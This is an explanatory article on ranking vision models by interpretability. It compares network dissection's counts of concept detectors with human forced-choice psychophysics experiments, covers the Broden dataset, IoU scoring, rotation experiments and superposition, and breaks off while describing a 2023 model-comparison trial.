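# Ranking vision models by interpretability: network dissection and human psychophysics

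## Units, concepts and the models being compared

Vision models are neural networks that take in an image and output a label, a caption or some other description of it. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens in between, and one branch studies the thousands of small pattern detectors inside a network one at a time. Two groups of researchers have ranked models by how interpretable these detectors are, and their rankings disagree.

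The older method, network dissection, scores each detector by how well the image regions that activate it overlap with regions that people have labelled with a concept such as "bus" or "grass". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used it in *Network Dissection* to rank four network designs. ResNet, the deepest, came first and GoogLeNet came third. The order of those four stayed the same when Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added a fifth design in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The newer method measures how well people can predict what activates a detector. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants example images for a detector and then asked which of two new images activates it more. They tested nine models, including several ResNets, and found none easier to interpret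 than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

Zhou and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with human-interpretable concepts, while Zimmermann and colleagues measure whether a person who has seen examples can predict a unit's response. A unit that detects a distinctive zigzag might be easy to predict and still score badly in network dissection, because the catalogue of concepts doesn't include that pattern.

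### Units and activation maps

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each with its own set of small filters. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes how strongly the input at each position matches the filter's pattern. The resulting grid of numbers is an activation map. Filters in the first layer take pixel colours as input, while filters in later layers take the previous layer's maps, so they can detect larger and more complicated arrangements. A unit in such a network is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter and its map treated as a single detector.

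*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the output of GoogLeNet's layer 4e as 832 channels of 14 by 14 positions. Each channel is a unit, with 196 activations per image. Zhou and colleagues show that in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, unit 225 of this layer activates on horses and dogs, and unit 759 on white ellipsoids and jets.

Network dissection uses a unit's whole activation map, because it compares where the unit is active with where a concept appears. Zimmermann and colleagues average the map into one number per image, which they use to find the images that activate the unit most.

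Vision transformers (ViTs), as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. The network then alternates between self-attention, which mixes information between patches, and a feedforward layer, which processes each patch separately with the same weights. Here a unit is one neuron of a feedforward layer. ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper, has twelve feedforward layers of 3,072 neurons each. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each neuron has one activation per patch, so its activations also form a grid, but the grid is a less reliable guide to location than in a convolutional network because self-attention may already have carried information to a patch from anywhere in the image.

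### Two ways to show what a unit detects

Natural exemplars are the images from a dataset that activate a unit most, or least. They are easy to find and view, but they show more than the feature the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top images would probably all contain birds, so a viewer could not easily rule out that the unit responds to beaks, claws or blue sky.

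Feature visualization tries to remove that surplus. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a synthetic image optimized for that unit. Since a unit may respond to several different things, researchers usually generate a batch of images and add a term to the optimization that makes them differ from one another.

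### From unit scores to a model score

Network dissection takes its concepts from Broden, an image dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled, with 1,197 labelled visual concepts. A unit counts as a detector for the concept it matches best, provided the match exceeds a fixed threshold. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units for "dog" add one to the total. To compare designs, the researchers used the score of each network's last convolutional layer as the score for the whole model.

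Zimmermann and colleagues instead rated each model by the mean human interpretability score of 84 randomly drawn units. A unit's score is the share of correct answers in the forced-choice test, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers drew a layer first and then a unit within it, because drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers of convolutional networks, which tend to have more units. They used a sample because testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars.

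A layer's count of unique detectors and the average interpretability of its units can diverge even if everyone agrees on how interpretable each unit is. For example, adding a hundred meaningless units to a layer lowers the average but doesn't change the count.

### Bases, polysemantic units and superposition

Both methods examine units one at a time, which assumes that single units are sensible things to examine. One can picture a layer's response to an image as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A basis is the set of directions in that space that one chooses to examine individually. The units supply one basis, but other bases describe the same point equally well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that networks represent features (properties of the input, such as a colour or a dog's snout) as directions in this space. The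 hypothesis doesn't require a feature's direction to run along a unit's axis.

Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features, a wheel with strength *w* and a snout with strength *s*. In the tidy case unit 1 outputs *w* and unit 2 outputs *s*. But training might equally have produced

unit 1 = 2*w* + *s*, unit 2 = *w* + 2*s*.

Now neither unit is clean. Unit 1 responds more to wheels and unit 2 more to snouts, but each responds to both, so someone looking through images that activate unit 1 would find snouts among the wheels. A later layer can still recover the wheel exactly, as (2 × unit 1 − unit 2) / 3, and the snout in the same way with the units swapped. Bau and colleagues make the general point that if you rotate all the activations of a layer and let the next layer undo the rotation, the network classifies every image as before, although each unit now holds a different mixture.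 We therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model's units are clean.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) emphasizes "unrelated". The word matters because a unit that responds to horses and dogs may simply be a unit for four-legged animals. Zhou and colleagues describe units 225 and 759 as responding to generalizations of a concept. One of them responds to white ellipsoids and jets, which share a shape, but a less charitable observer could call it polysemantic.

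The two-feature example shows a layer out of line with its units. It is not yet superposition, a term that Elhage and colleagues reserve for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. For that the example needs a third feature, say grass with strength *g*, added equally to both units:

unit 1 = 2*w* + *s* + *g*, unit 2 = *w* + 2*s* + *g*.

The values of the two units no longer determine the strengths of all three features. If both units have the value 3, the image may contain a wheel and a snout of strength 1 each, or grass of strength 3 alone. The old formula for the wheel now returns *w* + *g*/3, so grass raises the result even when there is no wheel. This is called interference, and a network can tolerate it when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If only one of the three features is present at a time, the ratio between the units' values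 (2:1, 1:2 or 1:1) identifies it.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to observe this, giving them five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to represent them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is room for many extra features. The superposition hypothesis holds that ordinary networks use this room. The toy networks make the hypothesis plausible but don't prove it, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

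Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. This makes the units' own axes special, which encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and say that the units of convolutional networks and the feedforward neurons of transformers have one. The transformer's residual stream, the running total that its blocks add to, has no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to ask whether one of its coordinates is interpretable.

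Adding units to a network may not give every feature its own. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that chance collisions between features at random initialization can leave polysemantic neurons behind even when neurons outnumber features.

### The model families

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and researchers then tried to improve on its design. It has five convolutional layers and, according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) kept the plain stack of layers but shrank the filters to 3 by 3 pixels, which let them build networks with 16 and 19 layers, known as VGG. GoogLeNet, from the same year, runs filters of several sizes side by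 side in each of its "Inception" modules and joins their outputs. It has 22 layers but only 6.8 million parameters, a twentieth of the 138 million in the 16-layer VGG.

ResNet has shortcut connections that add the input of each block to its output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) extended it to 152 layers in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. DenseNet, from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), uses concatenation instead of addition, so each layer receives the separate maps of all earlier layers in its block. After the vision transformer appeared, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) designed ConvNeXt to match transformers using only convolutions, as described in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*.

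The two research lines did not test the same members of these families. Only GoogLeNet appears in the same version in both.

| Family | In the dissection ranking | In the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlexNet | not tested |
| VGG | VGG-16 | not tested |
| GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet |
| ResNet | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 in standard, wide, robust and CLIP versions |
| DenseNet | DenseNet-161 | DenseNet-201 |
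| ConvNeXt | not tested | ConvNeXt-B |
| ViT | not tested | ViT-B in standard and CLIP versions |

### Training sets and training tasks

Models of the same design can be trained on different data. The version of ImageNet used here has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, most of them kinds of object. Places is a collection of images of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The dissection studies use two subsets of it, Places205 (2.4 million images in 205 classes) and Places365 (1.6 million images in 365 classes). Training on either collection is supervised, meaning the network learns to reproduce the labels that come with the images.

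Self-supervised training uses no such labels and derives its task from the data. A network might learn to colour a grey image, reassemble a scrambled one, or predict the sound that goes with a video frame. Zhou and colleagues collected a dozen such networks, nearly all built on AlexNet. Image-text training uses captions as its signal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, in which a network learns from 400 million images which text belongs with which picture. The CLIP models in the human study learned from LAION, a collection of the same size. That study's robust ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

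### Why rank whole models

A ranking can show whether a choice that engineers make for other reasons, usually accuracy, also raises or lowers interpretability. Bau and colleagues wanted to know which training conditions make a network's concepts more or less entangled. Zimmermann and colleagues initially hoped that scale would improve interpretability, for two reasons. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on more human-like features. Larger models also have more units, which reduces the need for superposition.

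Testing such ideas requires models that differ in only one respect. The standard ResNet-50 and its CLIP version differ in training data and task but have nearly the same architecture, and the self-supervised AlexNets differ in task with an almost constant architecture. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret. AlexNet and ResNet-152 differ in depth, wiring and the width of the last layer (256 units against 2,048), so we cannot tell from a difference in score alone which of these caused it.

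## Ranking models by counting concept detectors

Before network dissection, researchers had to ask people what each unit detects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015) for a network trained on Places and one trained on ImageNet. They found that 151 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer of the Places network detected objects, compared with 59 of 256 in the ImageNet network. The labels in Places only name scenes, so the Places network learned to detect objects without object labels. But every new network needed new raters, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has eight times as many units as the layer they studied. Network dissection replaces the raters with a fixed set of labelled images.

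Bau and colleagues define interpretability in terms of human concepts, because whether a network mixes up concepts depends on which concepts people regard as separate. In the ideal case, each unit matches exactly one concept. They don't expect real networks to reach this ideal, because earlier studies found that a concept often corresponds to several units together, but they can measure how close single units come. Their definition doesn't involve accuracy.

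### The labelled images

Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled") combines five older datasets. It has 63,305 images, according to the slides of a 2017 talk by Zhou, and its concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Parts of objects | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
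| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. For instance, "skyscraper" is both an object and a scene.

Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For example, an outline separates a dog from the grass around it, so researchers can check where in an image a unit is active as well as which images activate it. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

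The five datasets used different vocabularies, so the researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten examples. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in one of the older datasets counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

### How a unit gets its label

The method treats each unit as a segmenter and measures how well it outlines each concept across all the images. The network processes the images only once and needs no further training.

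First, the researchers run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation map for each one. They then set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all locations across all images. Each unit gets its own threshold because some units produce larger activations than others.

Activation maps are much coarser than images, so the next step is to enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels, using bilinear interpolation to fill in the values between the original grid points. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form a black-and-white mask of the unit's active region.

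The last step compares this mask with the region that people labelled. Write *M*(*x*) for the unit's active region in image *x*, and *L*(*x*) for the region labelled with a concept. The score of the unit for that concept is

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images. Summing before dividing means that activity on images without the concept also lowers the score, since it enlarges the union and adds nothing to the intersection.

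An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, or ten million pixels in all. The unit is then active on about 50,000 of them. Suppose also that every image has object labels, and that the overlaps are as follows:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels shared with the unit | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 30,000 | 12,000 | 68,000 | 0.18 |
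| Car | 100,000 | 9,000 | 141,000 | 0.06 |
| Road | 400,000 | 10,000 | 440,000 | 0.02 |

The union for "bus" is 50,000 + 30,000 − 12,000 = 68,000. Two concepts pass the cut-off of 0.04, but each unit keeps only its best label, so this one is a bus detector and adds "bus", but not "car", to the layer's list of unique detectors.

Only some of the images have texture labels, so the method calculates IoU for textures from those images alone. Suppose that 100 images have texture labels and three of those are striped, which makes 30,000 striped pixels. If the unit is active on 2,000 pixels in the 100 images, and 600 of those pixels are striped, its IoU for "striped" is 600 / 31,400, or 0.019. Including the other 900 images would lower the score to 0.008, because all the unit's activity there would count as error even though nobody had checked those images for stripes.

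### How strict the thresholds are

The cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance. If the unit in the example were active at random places, it would cover about 0.5% of the bus pixels, or 150, and its IoU would be about 0.002, roughly a twentieth of the cut-off.

The 0.04 threshold is much less strict if you expect a detector to be right most of the time. With the same numbers of active and labelled pixels, a unit would reach it by sharing about 3,100 pixels with the buses, although about 94% of its active region would lie on something else. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) later challenged the term "detector" on such grounds, reporting that even the most selective units it examined missed many objects, raised many false alarms, or both.

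Many units exceed the minimum IoU. Bau and colleagues' project page shows selected units from ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG networks trained on Places365, with IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293. Zhou and colleagues report bus and airplane detectors in DenseNet and ResNet with IoUs above 0.25. These hand-picked examples illustrate good detectors but don't show how common they are.

The researchers also tried cut-offs other than 0.04. These changed the number of concept detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks.

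The activation threshold has a larger influence on which labels the units receive. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of pixels counted as active between 0.25% and 4%. With a loose threshold, the best label for both a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses was the colour brown. With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, the method identified fewer objects. The way IoU is calculated partly explains this. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even if all its activity falls on that concept. Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it favours specific things over very common colours and large background regions.

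They acknowledge that the method can miss units whose concept is absent from Broden or more specific than any label in it. It also cannot find a concept that a group of units represents jointly, and the enlarged maps may be a few pixels out of place. But it scores every unit of a layer, and does so in the same way for every network.

### The ranking of network designs

The researchers first looked at how concepts are distributed within a network. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers, while the fifth and last, conv5, has more detectors for objects and parts. Because the last layer has the most semantic detectors, they used it to compare network designs.

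By number of unique detectors, the order in Zhou and colleagues' study is

ResNet > DenseNet > VGG > GoogLeNet > AlexNet.

The 2017 workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives exact counts of object detectors for the designs at the two ends of this ranking. The counts exclude detectors for scenes, parts, textures, materials and colours.

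| Network | Training data | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet detects about three and a half times as many different objects as AlexNet when both are trained on ImageNet, and about twice as many when both are trained on Places. It also has far more detectors for each object it detects, with an average of eleven compared with AlexNet's two when both are trained on ImageNet.

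ResNet's lead may be partly due to its wider last layer, which has 2,048 units against 256. Zhou and colleagues list width among the possible biases of their measure. But width doesn't fully explain the lead, because the share of units that detect some object is also higher in ResNet: 42% against 19% for the networks trained on ImageNet, and 38% against 32% for those trained on Places. The ranking also depends on the counting method, since VGG has the most unique detectors per unit. Zhou and colleagues preferred the total number of unique detectors because it better reflects the diversity of concepts that a network represents.

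Zhou and colleagues suggest that depth explains the order. In all the designs they examined layer by layer, higher layers have more object and scene detectors. Each layer combines the patterns of the previous one, so a deeper network should be able to build more complicated concepts. The ranking fits this idea only roughly, since VGG-16 ranks above the 22-layer GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 ranks above the 161-layer DenseNet. Zhou and colleagues write only that deeper designs "seem" to be more interpretable, and note that the designs also differ in the structure of their layers.

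### Training data

The comparison is cleaner between networks of the same design. Those trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, and Bau and colleagues rank the training sets Places365 > Places205 > ImageNet. Their explanation is that a scene consists of several objects, so a network that has to tell a kitchen from a living room benefits from detecting stoves and sofas. A network that classifies single objects has less use for detectors of other objects.

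ResNet has fewer units that detect objects when trained on Places than when trained on ImageNet (774 against 858), but they detect more different objects (84 against 75). Dogs account for some of the ImageNet version's extra detectors. They are the most frequent concept in both networks trained on ImageNet, which has many dog breeds among its classes. In the networks trained on Places, the most frequent concept is water for AlexNet and airplanes for ResNet.

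Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365. The number of unique object detectors first dropped and then kept rising. When they did the reverse, the number slowly fell. About half of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept in each direction (139 from ImageNet to Places, 135 from Places to ImageNet).

The units that changed often came to detect something that the new task required. When training switched from ImageNet to Places, two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. A detector for white dogs became one for waterfalls, which are also white. Most of the changes had a similar visual link. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object.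 Only eight showed no clear pattern. This is stronger evidence for the influence of training data than a comparison of two separately trained networks, because one can follow the same unit from one concept to the next.

### Training without class labels

The self-supervised networks scored lower than the supervised ones, and none came close to the AlexNets trained on ImageNet or Places. Nearly all the self-supervised networks are AlexNets too, so the difference is unlikely to come from the architecture. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors in the self-supervised networks but relatively few object detectors.

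The researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, published a results page for each of several networks, with the count as its title. The page for the network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame is *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The pages for two networks that learned from camera motion are *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. For comparison, the page for an AlexNet after long training on Places205 is *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Many of the detectors in the self-supervised networks are near-duplicates. The sound network has at least eight units for "banded", and one of the camera networks has at least ten for "lined".

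The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. A network that learned to colour grey images developed almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. The sound network developed some detectors for people and cars, both of which make recognizable noises. A network that learned to reassemble scrambled images developed some detectors for parts of objects, such as heads. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. On this view, textures are enough for colouring an image, so a network trained to do that has little need for object detectors.

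A further experiment supports this hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet to help write captions for images, using five human-written captions per image, and many object detectors emerged. Captions mention objects, so a network trained to help produce them must recognize those objects. Training without a fixed list of classes therefore does not always lead to a shortage of object detectors.

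### Random seed, dropout and batch normalization

A ranking is of little use if the count changes a lot when the same network is retrained. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet on Places205 three more times from different random initial values. All the networks were almost exactly 50.0% accurate and had similar numbers of concept detectors and unique detectors. This suggests that chance has little effect on the count, at least for AlexNet.

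Training length matters mostly at the beginning. Detectors for objects and parts begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. MIT CSAIL's page for the Places205 network after 12,164 steps lists *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, and many of the units are labeled with textures. After 1.2 million steps, the network had only 14 more detectors, for a total of 102, but the number of concepts had more than doubled to 64. Another 1.2 million steps changed little (*99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*).

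Individual units can change which concept they detect during training. One unit detected roads before it detected cars, and another detected roads before airplanes. But the researchers found no general progression in which units become texture detectors first and object detectors later.

They also changed two common training techniques. The first is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. AlexNet uses it in the layers after the convolutional ones. Without it, accuracy fell slightly to 49.2%, and conv5 had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

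Batch normalization had a larger effect. It rescales each unit's activations during training to keep their average and spread roughly constant, which speeds up training. The AlexNet with batch normalization was the most accurate of the variants, at 50.5%, but it had significantly fewer concept detectors, and its units matched the fewest concepts.

Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization removes differences in scale between units, which makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. A concept first represented by one unit could then become represented by a mixture of several. They did not test this intuition. Batch normalization alone cannot determine the ranking, because ResNet and DenseNet both use it throughout and still come first and second.

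### Rotating a layer

All these counts assume that a network's units are better to examine than other directions in the same layer. This was not the standard view when Bau and colleagues began their work. Szegedy and others had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units. If that were true, concepts would turn up in almost any direction, and labelling units would not show that units are special.

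To test this, the researchers took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced them with 256 random mixtures. They did so by rotation, which keeps all distances and angles between activation patterns the same and so loses no information. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for wheels (*w*) and one for snouts (*s*), a rotation by 45 degrees gives

unit 1 = 0.71*w* + 0.71*s*, unit 2 = 0.71*s* − 0.71*w*.

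With 256 units, each new unit combines all the old ones, using weights typically around 1/16 in size. The researchers then ran network dissection on the new units as if they were ordinary ones.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. The researchers also tried partial rotations. In the two-unit example, half of the rotation would turn the axes by 22.5 degrees, and unit 1 would become 0.92*w* + 0.38*s*, which is still mostly a wheel detector. In the real layer, the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number dropped in both, and it dropped further in the Places365 network, which had more detectors before the rotation.

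Some rotated units looked like better detectors than their scores indicated. For the concept "head", the images that most strongly activated the best rotated unit appeared highly consistent, but the unit's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit. A mixture of units can therefore look like a clean detector when judged by only a few top images.

Rotating the activations reduced the number of detectors without lowering accuracy, because the next layer can undo the rotation. To test whether a network can also learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places365, kept its convolutional layers fixed, and retrained the layers above them from scratch, once with the original activations and once with rotated ones. Accuracy was 50.3% before the experiment, 51.9% after retraining without rotation and 51.7% after retraining with it.

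The experiment supports two conclusions. First, training must push concepts towards the units' axes, because units match concepts far more often than random directions do. Second, accuracy does not determine interpretability as network dissection measures it, since one network can have five times as many unique detectors as another that performs equally well.

The experiment does not show that units are the best directions to examine. Random directions are a weak baseline because each mixes nearly all the units in the layer. A method that searches for good directions might find some that match concepts better than units.

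### Concept detectors and performance on new tasks

Bau and colleagues found that accuracy and interpretability tend to rise together in ordinary networks, although one can change without the other. Engineers often reuse a trained network for a new task by training a simple classifier on the activations of its last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues did this for their networks on action40, a dataset of images of people performing 40 kinds of action. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also reported a positive correlation on three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects.

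The correlation has some exceptions. ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet gave the best results on action40, although the version trained on Places365 has more unique object detectors. On the additional datasets, networks trained on Places did better on scenes and networks trained on ImageNet did better on objects. The researchers conclude that accuracy on a new task depends on how many concepts a network has and whether they suit the task.

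The correlation does not show that the detectors cause the accuracy. The supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in the plots, with the supervised ones ahead on both measures. Two such clusters can produce a correlation even if the number of detectors makes no difference within either. The rotation experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt, because rotating a layer would remove most of its unique detectors without making its activations any less useful for a new task. A simple linear classifier can reverse the rotation, just as the next layer of the network can. A more cautious reading is that good training on rich labels improves both the detectors and the accuracy.

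Labelled units can also help explain a network's individual decisions, including its mistakes, and this use doesn't depend on the correlation. A linear classifier multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results, so one can list the units that contributed most to a decision and read their labels. Zhou and colleagues report that in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the three units with the highest weights for the class "walking the dog" were two dog detectors and a person detector. In another example, the classifier chose "cutting vegetables" instead of "gardening", and the list included a table detector that had responded to the ground. These are individual examples, and the researchers did not test whether such explanations help people predict what a network will do.

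## Ranking models by how well people predict their units

Network dissection can only assign a unit a concept that is labelled in Broden. Researchers based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, instead judged an explanation of a unit by whether it lets a person predict how the unit will respond to new images.

Under this standard, researchers can check a prediction by running the image through the network, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing. Participants also don't need a name for what they see. The standard fits the reason for studying units, since someone who looks at a few dozen images for a unit usually wants to know what it does on all the others.

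Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 that people could test an explanation by using it to guess what a model computes. Earlier studies of this kind looked only at a model's final decisions, such as the class it assigns to an image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues applied the idea to units inside the network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so.

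### Natural exemplars against feature visualizations

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much feature visualization helps people. The technique was popular, but it produces noisy images unless researchers add rules that make them look more natural. It was also unclear whether the hand-picked examples in publications were typical. They used GoogLeNet, as earlier work on the technique had. They mention that some researchers considered this network very interpretable, while Bau and colleagues had found deeper networks more interpretable. Borowski and colleagues did not compare networks themselves.

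Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. In each trial, they chose which of two new photographs, the query images, activates a unit more strongly. To help them, most trials included reference images for the unit, nine that activate it very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The reference images were either natural exemplars or feature visualizations. The 45 units came from all nine of GoogLeNet's Inception modules. The researchers drew 36 of the units at random and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret.

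Synthetic feature visualizations helped participants answer correctly in 82% of trials, compared with close to 50% when they had no reference images. But participants did better with natural exemplars, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. With these, they were right in 92% of trials, felt more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

Using natural query images might give natural exemplars an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. Supporters of feature visualization also claim that synthetic images isolate a unit's feature more precisely. If so, those images should help people recognize the feature in a photograph.

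The second experiment had 10 expert and 13 lay participants and used 80 randomly drawn units. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that lay people can take part in comparisons between models, where far more responses are needed than a few experts can provide. Participants did worse when they saw a single strongly activating reference image than when they saw nine from each extreme of activation.

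Borowski and colleagues then reported that the units people found easy tended to respond to clear object parts or simple shapes. Difficult units often had very varied reference images, or images whose common feature didn't match any familiar concept. The researchers say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. People can evidently predict some units even when no one can say what those units detect.

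All of this took place in a laboratory, where participants sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated part of the first experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 130 people for each type of reference image. Natural exemplars again came out ahead, although the scores were lower than in the laboratory:

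| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with natural exemplars | Correct with feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first experiment | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Laboratory, second experiment | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Laboratory, second experiment | one strong | 73% | 64% |
| Online repeat | nine strong, nine weak | 84% | 65% |

All four rows concern the same network, yet the scores for natural exemplars alone range from 73% to 92%. A score therefore also depends on the units, the participants and the display. We can compare models only if these three factors are the same or the researchers sampled them in the same way.

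### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

A person can pass the forced-choice test with a wrong idea of what the unit detects. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to feathers, someone who thinks it responds to beaks will still choose the photograph of a bird over the one of a car.

The main experiment in the 2021 paper was harder to pass this way. The researchers took an image that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering part of the scene. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the image shows a bird and the unit responds to feathers, a person looking for the beak may well choose the wrong copy.

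The researchers tested 18 GoogLeNet units under five conditions, with 50 online participants in each. One group saw nine natural exemplars, another saw nine feature visualizations, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw natural exemplars blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. The last group saw no reference images.

Without reference images, participants were right in 60% of trials, which is above chance, probably because some guessing strategies work better than others. For instance, always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible is right in 63% of trials. With reference images of any kind, participants were right in 66% to 68% of trials, and the differences between the kinds were not significant. Even the blurred exemplars, which showed participants the relevant part of each image, were no better than the others.

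Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. The size of the occluding squares may partly explain the scores. Each square covered 40% of the image's width and height, so the two squares could overlap, and neither could cover a small feature without covering its surroundings. People did better when the two copies of the image differed more in how strongly they activated the unit.

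Even so, the gap between the two tasks is large. Online participants who saw natural exemplars were right in 84% of trials when they compared two different photographs, but in about two thirds when they had to know which part of one photograph mattered. A high score in the forced-choice test shows that people can recognize the kind of image that activates a unit, but not necessarily that they know what in the image causes the activation.

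### One trial in the comparison of models

The early experiments kept the network fixed and compared ways of explaining it. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues instead compared nine models, using the same kinds of explanation for the units in each. They again used the forced-choice test with two different photographs.

Suppose a trial is about a unit that responds to horizontal stripes. The participant sees nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activate the unit, such as a zebra, a window blind and a striped shirt, and nine on the left that activate it very weakly, such as a plate of soup or a cloudy sky. Two query images, a flight of stairs and a balloon, are in the middle, one above the other. The question on the screen is "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?"

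The participant answers by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to one of the images, with the number showing how confident they are. A frame then appears around the chosen image, green if they chose the stairs and red if they chose the balloon. The participant doesn't need to know that a neural network is involved, and the instructions don't tell them to look for colours, shapes or anything else in particular.

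The images in a real trial come from the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. For each unit, the researchers ranked the images by activation and prepared 20 trials. The 180 top-ranked images served as strongly activating references, and the next 20 as query images, one for each trial. To make the trials similar, they divided the references by rank into nine groups of 20 and gave each trial one image from each group. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking.

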